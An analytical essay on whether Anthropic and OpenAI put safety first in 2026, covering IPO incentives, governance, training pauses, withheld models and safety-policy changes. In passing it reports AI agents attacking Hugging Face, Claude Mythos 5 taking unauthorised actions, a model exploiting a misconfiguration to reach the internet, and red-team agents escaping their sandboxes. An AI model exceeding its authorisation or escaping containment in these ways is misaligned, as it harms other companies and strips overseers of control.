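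The prospectus also contains a business reason to speed up. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version helps to build the next. In a passage that Rai quotes, it presents this to investors as a way of "continuously accelerating our pace of development". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. Mowshowitz concludes that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. But Amodei wants the law to limit the same process. Anthropic tells investors that recursive self-improvement is a considerable safety risk, but says its investments in safety will let it use Claude for far more of its AI development than it does today.

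Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because it protects them if shareholders sue, so I wouldn't read much into the warning about "existential risks to humanity." The description of how Anthropic plans to make money is more informative, because investors can hold the company to it.

Investors knew about Amodei's call for a slowdown when they bought the shares. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to price them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and to sell about 980 million instead of 825 million. Shareholders may tolerate caution, or they may not expect much of it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

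The listing also affects people inside the company. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling all their shares, and the co-founders up to 365 days, though other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. The people who decide when to train and release the next models therefore do so while much of their wealth depends on the share price. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal financial motive.

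### What the trust and the foundation can do

Anthropic and OpenAI both have legal structures meant to protect their missions from investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these lets directors give up profit but does not specify when they should. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the duty.

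Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the company's mission harder to ignore. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trustees do not decide on training runs. To stop one, they would have to work through the directors they elect, and replace them if they refused.

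The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. This protects against investors who want faster releases, but not against the founders themselves. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with the employees, to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, and he describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. For now, whether Anthropic would stop depends largely on Amodei and the other six co-founders.

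OpenAI has moved further from its original structure. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 added a commercial arm that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation without the cap. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

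On paper the foundation is powerful. It can appoint and remove the company's directors. Before they allowed the restructuring, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that on questions of safety and security the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, and that a safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. That duty to the mission is stronger in law than Anthropic's general balancing test. However, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

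OpenAI's history is a reason to be cautious about relying on formal powers. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its authority to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The directors could not run a frontier lab without its researchers and its supplier of computing power. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they tried to remove a popular chief executive, especially since most employees hold valuable shares.

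### Is the call for a slowdown regulatory capture?

David Sacks called the labs' appeal for a slowdown a bid for regulatory capture. Bill Gurley has warned for years that established companies use regulation to keep out newcomers, and has applied this argument to AI. Both men are technology investors who may gain from looser rules, but their charge still needs an answer.

Dave Karpf, an academic who studies the manifestos of technology executives, makes a version of this argument that does not depend on bad faith. He trusts Amodei to mean what he says, but not Altman or Musk. Still, he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic wants the government to require testing and audits that it already does, which would cost its competitors more than they would cost Anthropic. In Karpf's view,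 all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them if they get in its way.

He has a point about some of them. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China, where the developer Moonshot sells a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A strict limit on Chinese computing power might make the world safer, and it would certainly help Anthropic.

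Other parts of the plan don't look much like regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for one weak national law that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei's November essay instead proposes that states be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that companies remain liable for harm even when they have complied with AI legislation. He also proposes speed limits on using AI to build AI, a practice Anthropic describes to investors as a source of its advantage. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, and these later proposals weaken that criticism.

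A sincere proposal for a coordinated slowdown can also be good for business. If Anthropic slows down alone, it risks losing most of its revenue as customers move to newer models elsewhere. If every lab slows down together, Anthropic's present models stay competitive for longer and it can spend less on training new ones. A lab motivated by profit and a lab worried about AI's dangers would therefore both prefer a coordinated slowdown to a unilateral one, so this preference isn't evidence of which kind of lab Anthropic is. Its actions when other labs refuse to join are better evidence. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone beyond hosting evaluators, but a month later the company postponed its next large training run.

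OpenAI's position can also be read both ways. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They also made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argue that safety research needs such systems. On either reading, they concede that good intentions may not be enough to slow a lab down, which is a reason to want rules even if the labs would profit from them.

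### Staff who object or leave

Employees see more of a lab's behaviour than outsiders do, and many of them chose their employer because of its promises about safety. Some have been disappointed. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had come second to new products. He then joined Anthropic, which gives some support to Amodei's argument about hiring.

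Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition once it became public. The number of former employees who criticised the company before then may understate how many had concerns, because some may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

Jacob Coxon's criticism of both companies is harder for Anthropic's defenders to explain, since he gave up unvested stock when he left. Still, a few departures from companies with thousands of employees don't show what most staff believe, especially since contented employees rarely write public letters saying so.

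Employees who think AI is dangerous may stay at a lab because they believe the work would be more dangerous without them, so staying doesn't show that they trust the lab. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In November, more than two dozen people told Axios about arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that some researchers wanted to pause training more powerful models, and several workers doubted how seriously management took safety. These sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can tell how common their views are.

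Open disagreement is partly a good sign, since a lab where nobody objected would be more worrying. But when a cautious researcher resigns, the public learns something and the lab has one fewer person arguing for caution in its next decision.

### The dispute over handing authority to AI

An Axios article published on 25 November 2026, six days after Anthropic's listing, raises a different doubt about motive. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and reports that a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe to do so. Mills also cited a slide from several years ago, which emerged in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".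 A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the idea the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

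Most of the remarks Mills attributes to Amodei fit this distinction. In February he said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could describe a self-driving car. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. There he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He offered this as one possibility and said the AI systems' judgements could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is close to governing. The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

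The report is weak evidence about Anthropic as a whole, because a consensus among "some employees" could involve twenty people or two thousand, and Amodei denies sharing it. But it does expose a gap in the argument that the labs' motives will lead them to act responsibly. The founders' fear of catastrophe is a reason to expect them to avoid extinction and large accidents, but not a future that they consider safe and many other people would refuse, such as one in which AI makes most of the important decisions.

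Switching to a rival would not obviously help either. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has also spoken against one. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Amodei and his rivals have a commercial interest in criticising each other. But OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research, so people who object to a handover have little reason to feel safer with OpenAI just because Altman condemns the idea more loudly.

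## What have the labs given up for safety?

Any lab can say that it cares about safety, so statements alone are weak evidence of its priorities. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped training runs, kept finished models off the market and moved engineers to safety work. Such an action is a costly signal if a lab that cared less about safety would be unlikely to take it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers might value a degree even if the student learned nothing useful. A degree is harder for a less able student to earn, so having one is evidence of ability.

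### When a sacrifice counts as evidence

A high cost is not enough to make a sacrifice informative. Suppose that holding back a model costs a lab C in lost revenue and lost lead, and earns it B in commercial benefits, such as fewer lawsuits, calmer regulators and easier recruitment. Let V be the value that the lab places on the extra safety for its own sake. The lab holds the model back when

V + B > C.

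A lab that cares only about profit will still hold a model back if doing so earns more than it costs. The decision is therefore evidence of real concern for safety only if it cost the lab more than it earned.

Nobody outside a lab can measure these quantities, but four questions help to estimate them. The first is what the lab gave up by acting. The second is whether it acted after an incident, because B is large when customers, courts and politicians are all watching. The third is whether rivals carried on, since a lab that stops when everyone else stops loses little ground. The fourth is whether outsiders can confirm the action, since otherwise a lab can gain the goodwill without making the full sacrifice.

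The timing of a sacrifice can matter more than its size. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab puts safety before profit. After a serious incident, a safety-first lab might pause 95% of the time and a profit-first lab 70% of the time, so seeing a pause would raise the estimate to only about 58%. Without an incident, the figures might be 30% and 5%, and a pause would raise the estimate to about 86%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a pause that no incident prompted is much stronger evidence that a lab puts safety first.

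The table applies the four questions to the main cases. It mentions two stages of training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns from a huge dataset. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

| Action in 2026 | Cost | Did an incident come first? | Can outsiders confirm it? | Did rivals carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Yes | Mostly OpenAI's word | Partly; Anthropic also paused some training that summer |
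| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | 11 days | Yes | Mostly OpenAI's word | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales from October | Yes, and internal tests went badly | The missing release, but not the reasons | Yes |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April to June | Sales, and part of its lead | No | Largely | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer | Several weeks of some training | Yes | Mostly Anthropic's word | Partly; OpenAI also paused some training |
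| Anthropic delays its next pre-training run, November to January | At least six weeks | No, according to Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic's word | OpenAI replied with proposals, not a delay |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models to improve their successors | Two weeks of a new model's help | No | Not yet | Yes; the wait binds only Anthropic |
| Anthropic keeps strict biology filters | Some customers in biology and medicine | No, but tests gave worrying results | Yes, by using the model | Yes |

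### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also began to monitor its models more closely, which adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring may be the larger sacrifice, because it continues after the pause ends. But it also helps OpenAI catch an agent before it attacks another company, which a lab that cared only about profit would want too.

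The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

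Stopping internal use for eleven days probably slowed much of OpenAI's other research. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Researchers may have used older models during the pause, which would have reduced the loss. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, as Business Standard reports, but hasn't said by how much.

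OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, and outsiders had no way to know about it in the meantime. The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

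The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than either pause. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but held back the finished product because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. Supporters of the labs say a responsible developer would do this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. By then Anthropic had released two new models.

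Commercial interest could also explain the wait. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that does things they haven't authorised, and OpenAI had just spent a summer apologising for agents that did. It already had another strong model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale. A profit-seeking company might also have waited, though perhaps not for as long.

OpenAI has also shifted staff to safety. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Some of this came from new hires and some from existing researchers who moved from other work, and the growth sped up after the Hugging Face attack. But the 77% increase doesn't show what share of OpenAI's effort goes into safety. If safety made up 10% of recorded work in January and everything else grew by 40%, its share would have risen only to about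 12%.

### Mythos and the cost of withholding a model

Anthropic's biggest sacrifice for safety was probably limiting access to Claude Mythos. The company had models of this class in February 2026. According to thezvi's *AI #163*, Mythos had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In April, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. It made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei says that selling the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

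Outsiders can confirm much of this, because the partners had the model and could see what it did, and ordinary customers could not buy it. The commercial loss is harder to estimate. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion in early April without selling Mythos to the public. That growth made the sacrifice easier to afford, but it doesn't show how much more Anthropic would have earned from a general release.

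A general release of Mythos could also have been disastrous for Anthropic. thezvi thought it would probably "break the internet". Criminals with access could have attacked hospitals and banks, and Anthropic would have faced the lawsuits and the political response. So B was high too, and even a fairly selfish company might have waited. Amodei can still fairly claim that Anthropic recognised the danger in time and accepted a visible loss of sales before anyone had been hurt.

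Withholding a model from customers also doesn't require a lab to pause development. Anthropic could restrict sales of Mythos and still train new models and use Mythos in its own research. If anything, serving fewer customers leaves a lab more chips for research. The restricted release is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will delay a dangerous product, but weaker evidence that it would stop building more capable models.

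Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon has the same limitation. Google announced the model on 30 September, the day before OpenAI restarted training, and at first restricted access to it, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. How much the restrictions cost Google depends on how long they lasted and how many customers wanted the model in the meantime. A company might also restrict a launch because it is short of chips, so the restrictions alone are weak evidence of Google's priorities.

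### Anthropic's training delays

Anthropic's first pause of training in 2026 was a reaction to its own failures. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The public learned of the pause only around the start of September. Two weeks earlier, Constantin had reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic paused only its higher-risk training environments and may have meant that it saw no need for a wider halt. But someone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI was pausing.

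On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January. He says that no incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company wanted to improve alignment and better protect its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Amodei promises to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of one model while it ran more tests. Unlike restricted sales, the internal limit could slow Anthropic's own research.

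Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei argues six weeks is a long time in this industry. The leading American labs are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models usually trail American ones by six to twelve months. On those figures, the six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and 12% to 23% of the lead over China.

The direct financial cost is probably modest by Anthropic's standards. Its third-quarter revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, a little over 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held before its listing. The loss would be larger if customers left for a rival and stayed. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new models to sell during the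 delay.

Some of the work also has obvious commercial value. Anthropic is using the time to build restricted computing clusters, protect its algorithmic secrets and replace outside software with its own, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Stolen weights could help a hostile state, and they would also help a competitor. The alignment and monitoring work is better evidence of concern for safety, because Anthropic keeps less of the benefit.

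Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after it had sold its shares, which makes the delay slightly weaker evidence of its commitment to safety. An announcement before the sale would have been more convincing because it could have lowered the share price. The people who made the decision still risked their own money, since the founders and many employees hold shares that they cannot yet sell.

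### Moving engineers and slowing the feedback loop

Along with the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Most of the first group came from the teams that handle pre-training, reinforcement learning and running the models. Engineers like these are scarce, and while they work on safety they are not making Claude more capable.

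Moving staff to safety work while the pre-training run is on hold is a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because some of them would have had less to do. Whether they stay in safety work once the run begins will be better evidence of what the lab has given up. Outsiders also can't tell from a headcount how much these staff contribute. An expert in making training faster may need months to become useful in alignment research, but could probably improve security or monitoring much sooner.

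Amodei also introduced a rule that when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Researchers may still use it for safety, alignment and security work during that time. The wait is meant to give them time to examine the model before it helps to build the next one, and so to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

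The rule delays Anthropic's progress by less than two weeks, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, going without it for two weeks loses slightly more than two days of work at the faster pace. The loss will grow if the gap between successive models widens. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities, and it calls the wait an experiment. Amodei would like the law to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, so his company's wait is less than a quarter of what he recommends.

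The wait is still interesting because it applies inside the company. Most earlier restrictions concerned what customers could buy, but supporters of a pause worry at least as much about what labs do with models that nobody else has seen.

### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

Anthropic has also made sacrifices that did not delay any model. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of his reasons for doubting the company's commitment to safety, and Amodei replied with a list of its sacrifices. thezvi compares the two lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

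Amodei's best example may be the strict filters that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, which also block many legitimate requests. Biologists joke about them, and Amodei says that competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser rules. He trained as a biologist and says the filters have been painful to Anthropic in a field it cares about. The example does well on all four questions. Anthropic continuously loses customers over the filters, no public disaster forced it to adopt them, anyone with an account can check that they exist, and rivals have not matched them.

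Other items on Amodei's list are harder to interpret. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, including those that operate through third countries, which loses it revenue. Its support for controls on chip exports has caused trouble with industry partners it depends on, but the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. In February 2026 it got into a public dispute with the US Department of War that Amodei says could have seriously damaged the company. He also cites its support for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

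Amodei also lists a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the offer price, far more than the likely cost of a six-week delay. But the contribution is evidence of Anthropic's generosity, which doesn't rule out its releasing a dangerous model.

Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and Claude now leading 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. It also includes changes to Anthropic's safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Amodei answers that the spending is ordinary business and predates his call for a slower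 pace, and that the policy changes gave Anthropic necessary flexibility. He also says the company could have handled some other matters better.

His answer about spending is reasonable if the question is whether Anthropic broke a promise, but it is less convincing as a reply about priorities. A company that spends a billion or two on a delay and hundreds of billions on computing power is still betting mainly on rapid progress, even though many of those chips will serve customers or run safety experiments. The dropped pledge is more ambiguous. Anthropic's own rules did not require it to delay the November run, so the delay is better evidence of what its leaders want now but offers less assurance about what they will do next time.

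thezvi accepts that the items on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, and doesn't regard any of them as a nefarious scheme. He thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's hand, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Sacrifices can't settle whether Anthropic is careful enough for the stakes, because they show how much a lab is willing to pay for safety and reveal little about how much safety the payment buys.

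### Do pauses after an incident count?

Sceptics can point out that both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents, as did Anthropic's in the summer. A lab that pauses only after an incident gives no protection against a catastrophic first accident. Pauses after incidents are also the kind a profit-seeking lab would be most likely to make.

One reply is that a small incident is useful information and a sensible lab should respond to it, just as investigators want airlines to ground aircraft after a near miss. Failing to pause would also have been strong evidence against the labs. In the example above, pausing after an incident raises the probability that a lab puts safety first only to 58%, but failing to pause lowers it to about 14%. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore avoided a large drop in that probability, even if they earned little credit for pausing.

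Proactive caution is also easier for some companies than for others. When Anthropic announced its November delay, it had tens of billions of dollars in new funding and two recent models on the market. The comparison with OpenAI would be fairer if Anthropic had announced a delay while it was short of cash or clearly behind its competitors.

### How much did the delay stop?

Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller research projects continue at Anthropic during the delay. He expects them to make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. If researchers find better training methods in December, the run that starts in January could produce a stronger model than a November run would have. This is a small version of the overhang that critics of the 2023 letter worried about.

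Continued research would be hard to avoid entirely, because safety researchers also need to train small models, and an experiment that makes a model easier to monitor may also make it more capable. Anthropic says it now assesses the effects of significant new algorithms on safety and monitoring before using them in training. If these assessments are strict, the continued research is less of a concern, but only people inside the company can see how strict they are.

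OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, similarly complains that OpenAI cannot see what standards other labs apply. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, four outside assessors signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, with less access than an employee has. They arrived too late to observe either of OpenAI's training pauses.

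### Do the motives matter?

V doesn't appear in a company's accounts. A lab might pause because it fears catastrophe or prosecution, is short of chips, or wants to influence Congress, and most real decisions probably have several causes. Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each item on his list.

A lab's motive for delaying a model hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the model was held back, since the delay gives researchers the same six weeks whatever the reason. Motives become important when predicting what a lab will do under greater pressure, because a lab that paused to please regulators may stop pausing once they lose interest.

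The same record could also fit a less flattering explanation. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic's behaviour reveals a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then spend its lead on a pause for alignment research. On this reading, short delays are compatible with racing. The paper also says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

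CA23, published on 29 November, predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead left when it reaches that point. The next day, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. If Anthropic's lead is that short and its rivals keep training, it could lose first place, a risk that a company intent only on winning probably wouldn't take. If its lead is several months, Anthropic can wait until January and still be ahead. If Anthropic extended the delay after a competitor had released a stronger model, that would be much better evidence that it will give up an advantage for safety than anything either lab did in 2026.

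## Have the labs kept their promises?

A lab that slows down voluntarily can also decide to speed up again. Promises are supposed to make its behaviour easier to predict, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made many since 2023, to governments, to their staff and in their safety frameworks.

A lab breaks a promise when it acts against it while the promise still stands. A weak promise, such as one to "consider" a pause, is almost impossible to break. A lab can also withdraw a promise before it comes due, which is more honest than breaking it but may protect the public just as little. Much of the argument about Anthropic concerns a promise it withdrew.

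### Three attempts to score the labs

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

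OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. The average was 53%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13.3%.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a promise, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, for example, but some of them may keep their security arrangements secret.

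The high scores can be misleading too. Anthropic got all four points for labelling AI-made images and sound, although its models produced neither. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research even though, in May 2024, it had disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if a company's other actions contradicted it.

The White House commitments were vague, and the frameworks that companies later wrote for themselves were supposed to be more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied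 the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Those percentages measure how strong the promises are, so a company could keep every promise and still score badly. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second can relax its rules in response, and a third can then cite both. The scores also depend on SaferAI's own idea of a good framework, since co-author Siméon Campos led the work on the ideal framework used as the benchmark.

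The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The table adds the numerical scores from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), where an A is worth 4.

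| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | Fourth place |
| IBM | 53.3% | Not graded |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% each | Not graded |
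| Cohere | 43.4% | Not graded |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% each | Not graded |
| Apple | 13.3% | Not graded |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Did not sign | F |

The index has limits. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns on AI policy, so a company could fairly say that some of its critics graded it. Its evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, so the index doesn't cover that summer's security failures or the training delays that followed.

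OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top two places in both rankings, which supports the claim that they are more careful than their competitors, but the index gives much less support to the claim that they are careful enough. The reviewers graded against an absolute standard, and no company scored above a C− for its preparations against existential risk. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

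### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or wait until they were ready. ASL-3, for example, came to cover models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

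Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists. One contains the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains the steps it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low, which Anthropic does not promise to take on its own. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls non-binding and grades itself on, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

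An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains a promise to delay. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

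A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI could be making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without meeting this definition, as long as the overall pace was constant or slowing.

The appendix therefore covers a race that Anthropic is clearly winning and a race in which every serious competitor is careful. In a close race against a careless rival, which is what many supporters of a pause fear most, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Its commitment now depends largely on what other developers do, whereas under the earlier versions it had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers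 would do the same".

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite partly by the difficulty of testing whether its models are dangerous. The models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that they are safe. But slower studies have not shown that they are dangerous either, and by the time researchers finish one, a more powerful model is available. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other companies would act together once a model crossed a threshold. It found that ambiguous results persuade hardly anyone, and that politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than safety.

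Anthropic also argued that a company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

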